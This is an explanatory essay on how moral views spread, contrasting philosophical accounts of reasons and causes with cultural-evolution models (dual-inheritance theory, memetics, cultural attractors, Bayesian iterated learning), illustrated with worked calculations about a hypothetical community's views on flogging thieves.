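# How Moral Ideas Spread: Argument, Selection and Persuasion Among People and AI Agents

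## Reasons, causes and the spread of moral views

Moral views are beliefs about what is right, wrong, fair or owed to other people. They change, sometimes within a lifetime, and two bodies of work try to explain how. Philosophers have mostly studied the reasons people give each other. Since the 1970s, researchers drawing on anthropology, cognitive science and evolutionary biology have studied what people learn from one another and how that learning changes a population over time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cultural Evolution* (2007) surveys the second body of work, which borrows many of its models from biology. Both groups can describe the same event, and it is not obvious whether their descriptions disagree.

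A hypothetical community of 1,000 people customarily flogs thieves in public. At the start, 100 of them think the flogging is wrong. A generation later, the population is still 1,000, and 700 think so.

One account explains the change by the arguments people heard. Someone pointed out that flogging hurts thieves more than it needs to, someone else pointed out that the courts flogged poor thieves and let rich ones off, and enough listeners thought these were good points. The other account explains the change by how the competing views spread. People picked up "flogging is wrong" more readily than "flogging is acceptable", kept it longer and repeated it more often, so its share grew. Each view is a cultural variant, a version of a belief, norm or practice that people can learn from others. Cultural selection is the change in how common variants are when people adopt or pass on some more than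 others. It does not alter the variants themselves.

The two accounts can both be true, although the first sounds like a story about people learning something and the second like a story about a catchy tune. People might have picked up "flogging is wrong" more readily because the arguments for it were good, in which case the first account only adds a detail that the second leaves out. The accounts conflict if the arguments had no effect on what people believed, for example if most people copied a respected judge and learned the arguments afterwards.

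Charles Darwin used both kinds of account in *The Descent of Man*. As Lewens points out in *Cultural Selection* (2024), Darwin explained the early moral instincts by natural selection, first among individuals and then among tribes, but did not use selection to explain how accepted rules of conduct later improved. He attributed that improvement to language, shared experience of what makes other people's lives go better, and reasoning, which he thought would lead people to extend their sympathy from the tribe to the nation and then to all nations.

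### Reasons and causes

A reason for a belief counts in its favour, while a cause brings the belief about or keeps it in place. A blow to the head, for example, can cause a belief without supporting it. The entries in a ledger can support a belief even if nobody has opened the ledger, in which case they haven't caused anyone to hold it.

Philosophers draw a similar distinction for actions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. A reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity, but a corrupt minister might instead introduce it to help her husband's low-sugar drinks company. Similarly, someone can have good evidence for a belief but hold it for another reason. Ye's *A Doxastic-Causal Theory of Epistemic Basing* describes two students, Anna and Barry, who have both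 done exceptionally well in a course and so have equally strong evidence that they will get an A. Anna believes she will get one because of this evidence, while Barry believes he will because he hopes so.

The usual explanation of the difference between Anna and Barry is causal. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation*, most analyses hold that a person believes something for a reason when having that reason causes or sustains the belief in an appropriate way. On this view, the reason for which somebody believes something must also be a cause of the belief.

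Donald Davidson defended the parallel claim about actions in 1963, when many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. He argued, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Donald Herbert Davidson*, that people often have several reasons for what they do but act on only one of them, and that only causation can account for the difference. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the debate, credits him with making this the dominant view. It still has critics. Hutto (1999) objects in *A cause for concern* that calling reasons causes does not explain how we determine which reasons we act for. That seems right, and it matters for anyone who wants to know why 600 more people oppose flogging. Reasons may still have changed those people's minds, but finding out which ones did takes more than Davidson's argument.

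The words "in an appropriate way" also raise a difficulty. In an example from Alvin Plantinga, repeated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone suddenly sees Sylvia, gets rattled, drops a cup of tea and scalds a leg. The belief "I see Sylvia" helped cause the belief "my leg hurts", but it is no evidence for it. Ye proposes that a reason has to cause the belief because the person takes it to support the belief. Someone who agrees with a speech against flogging because they love the speaker's voice would fail that test, even though the speech helped cause their belief.

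Keith Lehrer offers a harder case. A lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone believes he committed an eighth. The lawyer has absolute faith in tarot-style cards, and a reading convinces him that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then reexamines the evidence and finds a complicated line of reasoning that shows the client is innocent. He sees that the reasoning is sound, but he so badly wants the killer of all eight victims found that only the cards could have convinced him. Lehrer thought the reasoning could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman disagreed. He thought the lawyer does not know his client is innocent if he believes it only because of the cards.

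The community of 1,000 could be full of such lawyers. They can recite a good argument against flogging and even see that it is good, but they keep their view because everyone around them shares it. If they are surveyed about why they oppose flogging, they will give the argument rather than this social cause.

### Valid, sound and persuasive

Even if an argument did cause the change, it could have been a bad one. Logicians call an argument valid if its conclusion would have to be true if its premises were, so a valid argument can have false premises. *Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example that every toaster is made of gold and everything made of gold can travel through time, so every toaster can travel through time. Both premises are false, but the argument is valid. A sound argument is valid and has true premises, so its conclusion must be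 true.

An argument's persuasiveness is how likely it is to change the minds of those who encounter it, whether or not it is sound. Unlike soundness, persuasiveness depends on the audience, so the same argument can succeed in one town and fail in the next.

Here is a moral argument that might do well in the community:

> Flogging turns petty thieves into violent ones. A punishment that makes criminals more violent is wrong. So flogging is wrong.

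Suppose a valid argument against flogging thieves starts from the premise that flogging makes them more violent. It persuades people because everyone knows the story of a boy who was flogged for stealing apples and grew up to rob travellers. Suppose also that court records show that thieves who were fined turned violent just as often. The premise is then false, so the argument is unsound even though it is valid and persuasive.

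Now a second one:

> It is wrong to hurt a thief more than the purposes of punishment require. In this community a fine serves those purposes as well as a flogging does, and hurts less. So flogging thieves is wrong here.

An argument can be sound and still persuade nobody. Suppose that both premises hold up, but the evidence for the second is twenty years of court ledgers. A clerk reads from them aloud for an hour, during which some of the audience leaves and nobody changes their mind.

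Both arguments are against flogging, so an unsound argument could lead the community to a conclusion that a sound one also supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes the general point that a flaw in one argument for a conclusion is not enough to reject the conclusion. If we showed that the apple-thief story persuaded the community, we would learn something about how it changed its mind, but very little about whether it was right to do so.

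### A working standard for moral arguments

Calling the second argument sound assumes that all its premises are true, including "it is wrong to hurt a thief more than the purposes of punishment require". But can a moral claim like this be true?

John Mackie thought there were no moral facts. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* explains that he argued moral facts would have to be objective and necessarily motivating to anyone aware of them, and he found it wholly implausible that anything could be both. If Mackie was right, neither argument about flogging is sound in the logician's sense, so we can't use the word "sound" to distinguish the clerk's ledgers from the story about the apples. But the two plainly differ, and people who disagree about Mackie can still agree on the difference.

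Here, a moral argument counts as sound if its factual premises are true, its conclusion follows from its premises, and the people who accept its moral premises still accept them after examining them.

The factual part is the easiest to apply, since the apple-thief argument fails it. The inference need not be strictly deductive. Much moral argument weighs considerations against each other. For example, that a joke is funny is a reason to tell it, but that it will embarrass someone is a reason not to, and the conclusion depends on which reason is stronger. Such an argument holds if its premises still support the conclusion after the opposing considerations are given their proper weight.

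Inspecting a moral premise means asking whether people would still accept it after seeing what else it commits them to, how it fits with their other views and where they got it. Some defenders of flogging might start from the premise that "whatever our grandparents did to thieves was right". Most of them will probably give it up if they learn that their grandparents also branded the thieves' children. The premise that "it is wrong to hurt a thief more than the purposes of punishment require" seems much more likely to survive inspection.

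This standard does not settle whether there are moral facts, whether moral reasons depend on us in some way, or whether moral judgements describe anything. It also allows two communities to inspect their premises with equal care and keep opposite ones, in which case each could have a sound argument against the other. A third community might examine a cruel premise closely and remain comfortable with it. A realist, who believes in moral facts, will say that this community is mistaken, but the standard gives no grounds for that verdict. The standard also does not specify how much inspection is enough. People can use it to find factual errors, bad inferences and premises held only because no one has examined them, all of which a realist and a follower of Mackie can both recognise as faults.

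### The conditions for selection

The second account of the community claimed that one view spread by selection, a term with a fairly exact meaning. In *The Units of Selection*, Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's theory to three principles needed for selection: variation (individuals differ), differences in success (different types survive and reproduce at different rates), and inheritance (parents and offspring are correlated).

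Lewontin noticed that these principles assume little. They require no particular mechanism of inheritance, and he listed cultural inheritance among those that would work. They also apply regardless of why one type does better than another, and even when the types are not competing for something scarce. Two strains of bacteria with more broth than they can use are still under selection if one divides faster.

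Lewontin's wording required offspring to inherit fitness, but Godfrey-Smith (2007) points out in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* that they only need to inherit the trait. If tall people have more children and height runs in families, the next generation will be taller, even if height makes no difference to how many children that generation has. Inheritance can also be imperfect, as long as offspring resemble their parents more than they resemble randomly chosen members of their parents' generation.

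Variation means that some people in the community think flogging is wrong and others think it acceptable. Inheritance means that people who learn their view from an opponent of flogging are more likely to become opponents than people who learn it from a defender, though the copying need not be exact. The third condition holds if one view gains and keeps holders at a higher rate than the other. A rise in opposition from 10% to 70% does not prove that all three conditions held. The same rise could occur if most defenders moved away and newcomers who already opposed flogging replaced them, even if no one in the community learned a view from anyone else.

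Moral views also differ from genes in that people revise them on purpose. Some writers have thought that selection requires random variation, but Godfrey-Smith argues that it can act on variation already biased toward useful changes, although selection may then explain less of the result.

### What "success" means for an idea

An animal succeeds, roughly, by surviving and leaving offspring, but it is less clear what counts as success for an idea. Ramsey and De Block (2015), in *Is cultural fitness hopelessly confused?*, collect several definitions from the literature. Some define success as the chance that others will imitate a given person, and others as the chance that a variant, such as an idea, will survive and be copied. The second kind of definition is better for studying how moral views spread, because an admired person can have many imitators while one of that person's opinions fails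 to spread.

Liane Gabora has argued that fitness makes no sense for culture, because an abandoned idea can come back into use and so there are no clear generations to compare. Ramsey and De Block answer that one can instead measure change over a period of time, as biologists often do for organisms whose generations overlap.

The success of a moral view over a year is the number of people who hold it at the end divided by the number who held it at the start. The final count includes both those who kept the view and those who picked it up from them. Keeping a holder counts as much as gaining one, so a view that wins people over but loses them within days is not doing well.

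Some arithmetic shows how small an advantage would do. Call the success of "flogging is wrong", divided by the success of its rival, *w*. If *p* is the share of people who hold the view this year, next year's share is

*p′* = *wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*)

This is the same as multiplying the ratio of opponents to defenders by *w* every year. To go from 100:900 to 700:300, that ratio has to grow 21-fold, and *w* = 1.13 is enough to do that in 25 years. The opponents' share is about 27% after ten years, 56% after twenty and 70% after twenty-five. So an advantage of 13% a year, too small to notice from month to month, could turn a small minority into a large majority.

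But the figure of 1.13 came from the outcome, so it cannot also explain it. David Sloan Wilson, whom Ramsey and De Block quote, illustrates the problem with Beethoven: if the opening of the Fifth Symphony counts as a powerful idea only because it is common, "we have achieved no insight". Avoiding this circularity would require measuring the advantage separately, for instance by presenting both views to people who had encountered neither and recording which one they adopted, remembered and passed on.

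Even a good measurement would not show why the view did better. *Intuitive Theories and the Cultural Evolution of Morality* (2024) proposes that people's everyday theories of right and wrong can succeed because they are easy to think with or because they improve the reputation of whoever holds them. Neither advantage makes a view correct or incorrect. If people had listened to the clerk's argument, it could have produced the same 1.13 as the story about the apples or a general wish to be seen agreeing with the judge.

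Sceptics about cultural selection object most strongly here. Lewontin himself, writing with Joseph Fracchia in 1999, denied that culture has any real counterpart to reproduction and natural selection. A milder objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy connects with Elliott Sober, is that talk of selection adds little to what historians and social scientists were already doing if a view spreads because of what particular people tend to notice, keep and repeat, and if those tendencies depend on their history and circumstances. In the case of the 1,000, historians and social scientists would want to know what people heard about flogging, from whom, and what made them believe it.

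## How dual-inheritance theory explains the spread of ideas

Dual-inheritance theorists use mathematics to answer the same questions. They make assumptions about whom people learn from, what they prefer to adopt and what they change before passing it on, then calculate what happens to a population that learns this way. The anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson set out the theory in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985).

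Dual-inheritance theory holds that people inherit both genes and culture. They get their genes all at once from two parents, but they pick up culture over a lifetime from parents, teachers, friends and strangers, and can pass it on to people who are not their children.

Dual-inheritance theory treats culture as inherited, rather than as one more effect of people's surroundings, because beliefs pass from person to person. A drought stops affecting people when it rains, but a belief can outlast whatever started it, and its future depends on who holds it now. In *Culture Is Essential*, the opening of their 2005 book, Richerson and Boyd use the example of violence in the American South, where the homicide rate between 1865 and 1915 was ten times the national rate when they were writing. They cite the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen, who attribute the region's violence to a culture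 of honour, in which men learn that they must answer an insult. On this view, boys in Tennessee and Ohio could have much the same genes and still learn different rules about whether an insult calls for a fight.

Genes influence what people find easy or attractive to learn, and culture influences which genes spread. For example, genes for digesting milk as adults became common among peoples who kept dairy herds.

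Boyd and Richerson divided the causes of cultural change into several forces. One is chance, as when the only person who knows a song dies. The others push change in a particular direction, and the community of 1,000 in which 100 people think flogging thieves is wrong can illustrate each of them. As before, *p* is the share who think so, starting at 0.1.

### Content bias

Content bias is a preference for some variants over others because of their content. It can affect what people remember as well as what they choose. Sperber and Claidière (2008), in *Defining and explaining culture*, imagine a comedian who tells two new jokes on television. Equal numbers of viewers take up each joke, but within a month 80% of them have forgotten one and only 20% have forgotten the other. The better-remembered joke will probably become a standard joke. A moral view could likewise spread because it is easy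 to remember, or it could spread because people find the argument for it convincing.

Henrich (2001), in *Cultural Transmission and the Diffusion of Innovations*, gives a simple way to derive the equation. Each person meets one other person a year, chosen at random, and compares views. The change in *p* is then

*Bp*(1 − *p*)

where *B* measures how much more readily people switch to one view than to the other. Of the 900 defenders of flogging, a tenth, or 90, meet an opponent. If *B* is 0.2, a fifth of those 90 change their minds. That makes 18 new opponents, and *p* rises by 0.018. *B* does almost the same work as *w* − 1 did in the earlier formula for a view's success.

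The yearly gain starts small because few defenders meet an opponent. It peaks at about 50 people when the community is evenly split, then shrinks as defenders become scarce. Opposition passes 70% in the sixteenth year. *Model 3*, part of an online tutorial on simulating cultural change, uses the same equation and notes that *p*(1 − *p*) is the formula for variance, so content bias is strongest where people disagree most.

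### Prestige and success

People also choose whom to learn from. Prestige bias is the tendency to copy people whom others admire, and success bias is the tendency to copy people who do well, such as the farmer with the best harvest. Henrich uses the same equation for these biases, except that *B* depends on who holds the view. If the judge and the richest merchants oppose flogging, *B* could be 0.2 even if nobody has heard any arguments.

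Copying the judge might be sensible if the judge has read the court records. But people also copy those they admire in matters unrelated to the reason for their admiration. Henrich's example is Americans who would wear the basketball player Michael Jordan's cologne or shave their heads as he did. Prestige has many sources, including personal charm and public office, and Richerson and Boyd (2005) say in *Not By Genes Alone* that they have no idea how many kinds of prestige-based copying there are.

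### Conformity

A learner who copies someone at random will probably adopt the majority view, because most people hold it. If 70% of people hold a view, the learner has a 70% chance of adopting it. Conformist bias raises that chance above 70%.

*Model 5*, from the same tutorial, follows Boyd and Richerson in having each learner consult three people at random. Without conformity, a learner who hears from two opponents and one defender has a two-thirds chance of becoming an opponent. Conformity raises that chance by *D*/3, and lowers the chance by the same amount for a learner who hears from one opponent and two defenders. Adding up all the combinations gives a change in *p* of

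*Dp*(1 − *p*)(2*p* − 1)

With *p* at 0.1 and *D* at 0.2, this comes to −0.0144. Of 1,000 learners, 243 hear from exactly one opponent of flogging. Without conformity, 81 of them would become opponents, but with it only about 65 do. Another 27 learners hear from exactly two opponents, and conformity raises the number of them who become opponents only from 18 to about 20. One learner hears from three opponents and becomes one either way. Conformity therefore lowers the total number of opponents from 100 to about 86.

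Conformity and content bias can therefore pull against each other. Henrich combines them by giving conformity a weight *c* and the other biases the remaining weight:

*B* = *b*(1 − *c*) + *c*(2*p* − 1)

Suppose people prefer "flogging is wrong" for its content, with *b* at 0.2, but give a quarter of the weight to what most people think. The two pressures then balance when 20% of people oppose flogging. Below that share, the view loses supporters despite its content, and above it, the view spreads to everyone. A community that starts with 100 opponents would lose them, while one that starts with 250 would end flogging.

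Henrich thinks a mild version of this explains why many innovations start slowly. In two farming communities in Iowa, hybrid corn took nine years to reach 20% of farmers and only six more to reach 99%. Governments sometimes pay people to adopt a new practice until perhaps 20% to 30% have done so, after which it often spreads without the payments.

### Guided variation

In guided variation, learners use reasoning or trial and error to alter what they received in a consistent direction, then pass on the altered version. In the processes described so far, people adopted a view that someone else already held. Sperber and Claidière give the example of a foreign stew. Cooks who take up the recipe all adjust it towards the local cuisine, and eventually the adjusted stew is the one everybody knows.

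Henrich's model of individual learning can be illustrated with a farmer who plants a small patch of a new wheat. The harvest is noisy evidence about which wheat is better, so the farmer switches only if the difference is large. A farmer who demands a larger difference makes fewer mistakes but takes longer to change. Let *a* be the share of people who get clear enough evidence in a given year, and *H* the share of those people whom it leads to the new variant. The change in *p* is then

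*a*(*H* − *p*)

which is Henrich's equation with the letters changed. If *a* is 0.2 and *H* is 1, then 200 people think flogging through this year and all of them conclude that it is wrong. Twenty of them already thought so. The other 180 are new opponents, and *p* rises by 0.18.

People can compare farming methods by weighing the harvests, but they can't settle moral questions by measurement. They can find out whether fined thieves steal again, but not how much suffering a punishment can justifiably cause. So *H* describes where people's reasoning leads them, which isn't necessarily the right answer. If everyone in the community reasoned from the premise that their grandparents were right about thieves, *H* would be close to 0.

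The table gives the number of opponents that each force adds or removes in one year, for a population of 1,000.

| Share already opposed | Content bias (*B* = 0.2) | Conformity (*D* = 0.2) | Guided variation (*a* = 0.2, *H* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | +200 |
| 10% | +18 | −14 | +180 |
| 50% | +50 | 0 | +100 |
| 90% | +18 | +14 | +20 |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top row shows the difference between content bias and guided variation most clearly. When everyone accepts flogging, content bias has no effect, because there is no other view to prefer. Guided variation has its largest effect here, since people can work out a view that nobody around them holds. It stops only when *p* reaches *H*, which is 1 in this example, so everyone ends up opposed. If *H* were 0.5, guided variation would pull even a community unanimously against flogging back towards an even split. *Model 2*, which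 covers the case where *H* is 1, likewise finds that the favoured variant takes over even if nobody holds it at the start.

Reasoning is ten times as strong as content bias in the table, but that depends on setting *a* at 0.2. This assumes that one person in five rethinks flogging every year and reaches a firm conclusion, which seems far too high for most moral questions. Suppose *a* is 0.005, or five people in 1,000, and *D* is still 0.2. Reasoning adds four or five opponents in the first year, while conformity removes 14. Opposition then falls from 10% to a little under 3% and stays there, because conformity wins people back as fast as reasoning produces new dissenters. For opposition to overcome conformity and keep growing, *a* has to be above 0.025. Below that, people could keep reasoning their way to the same conclusion for centuries without it ever catching on.

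### Natural selection and monogamous marriage

A view can also spread without anyone changing their mind, if the people who hold it live longer or raise more children who learn it from them. If opponents of flogging raise 20% more children than defenders do, and every child keeps the family view, opposition would rise from 10% to about 11.8% in a generation. Content bias produced a similar rise in a year.

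This force need not favour the views that lead to the most children. A teacher or priest who has no children can still pass a view on to hundreds of other people's children. A chapter of Boyd and Richerson's 1985 book covers such conflicts between cultural and genetic evolution, including the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that came with modernisation.

Whole societies can also carry a variant, and Henrich, Boyd and Richerson used this idea to explain the spread of monogamous marriage. Most societies that anthropologists have recorded allowed a man to have several wives, and the rich and powerful men who could have kept that rule had the most to lose from changing it. In a town of 100 men and 100 women, if the ten richest men marry three women each, 70 women remain for the other 90 men, and at least 20 men stay single. Henrich and his colleagues argued that unmarried men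 commit more crime, and that husbands who cannot seek more wives invest more in their children. Societies with monogamous norms would then be safer and more productive, and would tend to outcompete their neighbours.

If this hypothesis is right, monogamy spread because of its effects, whatever people's reasons for adopting it. A congregation could have accepted the norm because a preacher said that God demands one wife. Lower crime is a fairly good reason for the norm, but nobody would have needed to think of it. The history is harder to interpret than the model, though, because monogamy also spread with Christianity and European power. Its effects on crime may therefore have contributed less to its success than the hypothesis suggests.

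### Where an argument can enter

The theory has no separate force for argument, but an argument can work through the forces it does have. Suppose this time some people stay to hear the clerk read the court ledgers, which show that fines deter thieves as well as flogging does.

One listener has heard both views on flogging all her life and never made up her mind. She joins the opponents because of the evidence in the ledgers. This is content bias, because she used the argument to choose between two existing views. Another listener has never met anyone who objects to flogging. He combines the evidence in the ledgers with his existing belief that a punishment should not hurt more than it has to, and concludes that the flogging should stop. This is guided variation, because he used the argument to reach a view that was new to him.

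The two listeners heard the same argument and reached the same conclusion, but it matters which of them is typical. If most people are like the first, the argument can help only where people can already compare opponents with defenders. If enough are like the second, a clerk could start a change even in a town with no opponents. The two processes also work together. A third listener might decide that flogging is wrong for petty theft but right for robbery, which gives everyone else a new view to accept or reject. And if the argument persuades only the judge, prestige bias may still spread the judge's view to others.

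An experiment by Eriksson and Coultas shows that one preference can act at both points. *If we are all cultural Darwinians what’s the fuss about?* (Acerbi and Mesoudi, 2015) describes the experiment. In one version, people retold stories along a chain, and the disgusting parts survived better than the rest. In another, people could not alter the stories and only chose which to read and pass on, and they again favoured disgusting ones. The effect seems to have been larger in the second version, where the least disgusting material disappeared completely. The participants were responding to disgust rather than to an argument, and they were not deciding a moral question. Sperber and Claidière doubt that content bias and guided variation can be clearly separated, since people tend to reshape whatever they learn into something easier for them.

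### Telling the forces apart

Henrich thought the shape of a curve, such as one plotting the yearly number of opponents, would often be enough to show which force had been at work. Guided variation makes its largest gains at the start and then slows down. Biased transmission, his term for the content, prestige and conformist biases together, starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off, which produces an S-shaped curve. More than 3,000 studies have looked at how innovations spread, and most of the curves are S-shaped. One exception is the spread of the antibiotic tetracycline among doctors who had little contact with colleagues. Henrich concluded that people mostly pick up new behaviour from each other and much less often work out the advantages and disadvantages for themselves.

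The inference has not held up well. Mesoudi (2020), in *Cultural selection and biased transformation*, calls the curve's shape an unreliable guide, because later work showed that individual learning can also produce an S-shaped curve if some people change more quickly than others. Henrich had considered such variation and thought it did not matter. Even if he were right about corn and antibiotics, moral views might spread differently.

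Mesoudi suggests looking at population size instead. In his simulations, copying the best variant worked faster in large populations, which contain more variants to choose from, while individual transformation worked at the same speed regardless of population size. He also recommends studying detailed histories, and his best example is the violin. Between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, the sound holes changed from circles to the modern f-shape, which carries sound much better. The changes were small enough to have been accidents of manufacture, and makers copied the violins that sounded good. Two nineteenth-century makers, Savart and Chanot, tried to design better violins from scientific principles, but theirs sounded worse than those developed through selective copying. Violin makers could judge a design by its sound, however, while people choosing between moral views have no equally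 good test.

The list of forces may also be incomplete. *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution* argues that Boyd, Richerson and Henrich have neglected approval and disapproval, which can teach a norm much as reward and punishment do. Someone who stops defending flogging because two neighbours scowl would look like a conformist in the yearly counts, but might not know what the majority thinks.

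Richerson and Boyd write that the strengths of the forces in real cases "are scarcely known", and that they mostly had to choose examples in which one force arguably dominates. They also doubt that individual reformers usually achieve much, and note that Gandhi could not persuade Hindus to reform the caste system.

### Whether to call it selection

Boyd and Richerson have mostly avoided the term "cultural selection". They say "biased transmission" when people prefer some variants or some teachers, and list natural selection as a separate force. Acerbi and Mesoudi think "selection" is the right word for content, prestige and conformist biases, but not for guided variation, because it changes the variants themselves. The Price equation, a general formula for evolutionary change, has one term for selection and another for changes to the variants, although Mesoudi warns that the match is imperfect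 for culture.

Acerbi and Mesoudi have the better case if Lewontin's conditions are the test, since under those conditions a learner's preference can select just as a predator can. Boyd and Richerson's term, "biased transmission", still has some merit because it reminds readers that the result depends on what learners prefer. The mathematics is the same under either name. Henrich points out that researchers in economics, genetics and epidemiology each independently derived the equation he uses for content bias.

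## Copied or rebuilt: memes and cultural attractors

Dual-inheritance theory allows for both faithful copying and alteration. The biologist Richard Dawkins focused almost entirely on copying. In *The Selfish Gene* (1976), he proposed that culture has a counterpart of the gene, which he called a meme, that passes from brain to brain when people imitate each other. His examples included tunes, catchphrases and ways of making pots. Memetics is the study of culture in terms of memes.

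On this view, genes and memes are both replicators, meaning things that get copied. A gene can spread while harming the animal that carries it, and Dawkins thought the same was true of memes. One of his examples was blind faith. A belief that discourages people from questioning it will tend to last longer, whether or not it is true or does them any good. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, who developed the idea, compared some beliefs to the lancet fluke, a parasite that gets into an ant's brain and makes it climb a blade of grass. The ant gains nothing, but to reproduce, the fluke needs a sheep or cow to eat the ant.

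Suppose the defenders of flogging thieves say that flogging is acceptable and that only a friend of thieves would doubt it. The second claim protects the first, because people with doubts will keep quiet. Opponents could do the same by adding that only a brute would disagree with them. Memetics implies that a view can become popular without being true or useful. It doesn't imply that popular views are false or harmful, since people may well repeat a view because it is true.

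### Sperber's objection

The anthropologist Dan Sperber agrees that culture consists of many small items that become more or less common, but he denies that people copy them. In *An Epidemiology of Representations*, Sperber (2005) says that communication is not "a xerox machine". A speaker's words are evidence of what the speaker means, and listeners combine that evidence with what they already know to form their own thought. They usually want something useful to them, and an exact copy of the speaker's thought would seldom be useful. For example, someone who watches a friend cook a soufflé wants to make a good one, without repeating the friend's mistakes.

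*How Darwinian is cultural evolution?* (Claidière, Scott-Phillips and Sperber, 2014) gives the example of a child learning the word "dog". She can imitate the sound, but she can't observe the meaning. She hears an adult call a terrier a nice dog and has to work out that the word also covers poodles but not cats. Rebuilding an idea from partial cues in this way is called reconstruction. People do it even when they copy written words. If a lecturer misspells a word on the board, a student will often write the correct spelling in her notes without thinking about it.

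But if people change nearly everything they learn, we need to explain why stories, recipes and moral rules last for centuries. Frequent random errors would soon garble them, and variants would change too quickly for selection to have much effect. Sperber's explanation is that people who share the same psychology or local knowledge tend to change things in the same direction. Children hear adults apply the word "red" to many shades, but human colour vision makes one region of red stand out, so nearly all of them end up with the same idea of a typical red. No such shared tendency fixes the meaning of "crimson", and people disagree about it much more.

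An attractor is a version of an idea that people tend to move towards as each person reconstructs it from what they heard. Suppose a woman hears the clerk's argument for fines and tells her family that flogging is cruel, and her son repeats this to his friends. If most listeners simplify the argument this way, the town will end up saying that flogging is cruel, as it would have after many other speeches.

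Sperber calls his approach the epidemiology of representations. A representation can be mental, like the woman's belief, or public, like her remark at supper, and culture consists of long chains in which each kind causes the other. He borrowed the term because epidemiologists explain what happens in a population by what happens inside individuals and between them. Sperber (1996), in *Author’s presentation of Explaining Culture*, gives exact copying only a small place, as the limiting case in which the transformation happens to be zero.

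An attractor is a statistical pattern rather than a force, and its causes are called factors of attraction. Buskell (2017), in *What are cultural attractors?*, sorts these causes into three kinds: what people bring to learning, what makes them want to use or pass on a variant, and what their surroundings allow. His example of the second kind is the Manchu haircut, a shaved head with a braid at the back, which became very common after the Qing dynasty made it compulsory on pain of death. A moral rule could become an attractor in the same way, so evidence that a moral view is an attractor does not show that people find it natural or convincing.

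### Four nested frames

Claidière and his co-authors place memetics in a set of four frames, adapted from a diagram by Godfrey-Smith. Each frame is a special case of the one above it.

| Frame | What has to be true | How it could apply to flogging |
|---|---|---|
| Populational | There are many items of different types, and the frequency of the types can change | 100 people oppose flogging at first and 700 do later |
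| Evolutionary | Earlier frequencies largely explain later ones | The number of opponents this year depends on what people thought last year |
| Selectional | Items reproduce, with variation, inheritance and differences in success | Opponents pass on roughly their own view, and win more people over than defenders do |
| Replicative | Copying is what secures the inheritance | People learn a sentence against flogging and repeat it word for word |

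Memetics belongs in the last row, and most dual-inheritance models belong in the third because they require inheritance but not exact copies. Claidière and colleagues argue that much of culture is evolutionary but not selectional.

### Two moral views in a matrix

To show what evolution without selection would look like, they introduce the evolutionary causal matrix, which they present as a sketch rather than a finished model. It has a row and a column for each type. The entry in row X and column Y is the average number of Ys that each X causes at the next step, so the matrix can represent an X that causes Ys as well as more Xs.

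Let A be the view that flogging is wrong and B the view that it is acceptable. Each person teaches one learner, and the learners then replace their teachers.

| | Learner holds A | Learner holds B |
|---|---|---|
| **Teacher holds A** | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| **Teacher holds B** | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The 0.3 means that three in ten people taught by a defender of flogging end up opposing it. A father might describe to his daughter exactly how the town flogs thieves, and she might be horrified.

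In the community of 1,000, 100 people hold A at the start. They teach 100 learners, of whom 90 hold A. The 900 defenders teach 900 learners, of whom 270 hold A. That makes 360, so opposition goes from 10% to 36% in one step. If *p* is the share who hold A, the next share is

*p′* = 0.9*p* + 0.3(1 − *p*) = 0.3 + 0.6*p*

which gives about 52% after two steps, 61% after three and 67% after four. The share settles at 75%. At that point the 750 opponents lose 75 learners to the other side and the 250 defenders also lose 75, so the totals stop changing. A community that starts with everyone opposed to flogging would fall to 90% and then drift down to the same 75%.

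Every teacher has exactly one learner, so neither view has more descendants per teacher. Opponents pass on their own view more faithfully, 90% of the time against 70%, but this alone could not have made A grow, since the first 100 opponents produced only 90 new ones. The other 270 new opponents learned from people who believed the opposite. In the Price equation, the selection term is therefore zero, and the whole change comes from the term for changes to the variants.

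In a selectional matrix, each opponent might produce 1.13 new opponents and each defender one new defender, with the other two entries zero. This matrix gives the earlier formula for *w*, and opposition keeps rising towards 100%. As with content bias, opposition can grow only if there is at least one opponent to begin with, whereas under the first matrix a town of 1,000 defenders would have 300 opponents one step later.

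A variant can even become more common than a rival that has more descendants per use. Claidière and his co-authors imagine English speakers borrowing the Latin word "data", which some pronounce "dar-ta" and others "day-ta". Each use of either pronunciation leads to five more uses of the same one. But each "dar-ta" also leads to four uses of "day-ta", which fits English better, while each "day-ta" leads to only 0.1 uses of "dar-ta". So "dar-ta" has 9 descendants per use and "day-ta" has 5.1. Yet "day-ta", which starts out extremely rare, ends up with 86% of uses.

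Like *w*, the 0.3 does not show why people came to their view. The daughter might have reasoned well about punishment, or she might have been squeamish about blood.

### Chains of learners

In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) derived such numbers from an explicit theory of learning. They studied iterated learning, that is, chains in which each person learns a language from what the previous person says, then speaks to the next learner. Their closing remarks extend the result to legends, religious concepts and social norms.

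The learners in their model are Bayesian. Each one starts with a prior, *P*(*h*), which is the probability they give to a hypothesis *h* before hearing anything. They then hear some data *d* and work out a posterior, the probability they should give to *h* afterwards:

*P*(*h* | *d*) = *P*(*d* | *h*)*P*(*h*) / *P*(*d*)

Finally, learners adopt a view by sampling, so a learner who gives a view a probability of 70% has a 70% chance of adopting it. People often behave like this in experiments, although they would be right more often if they always chose the most probable view.

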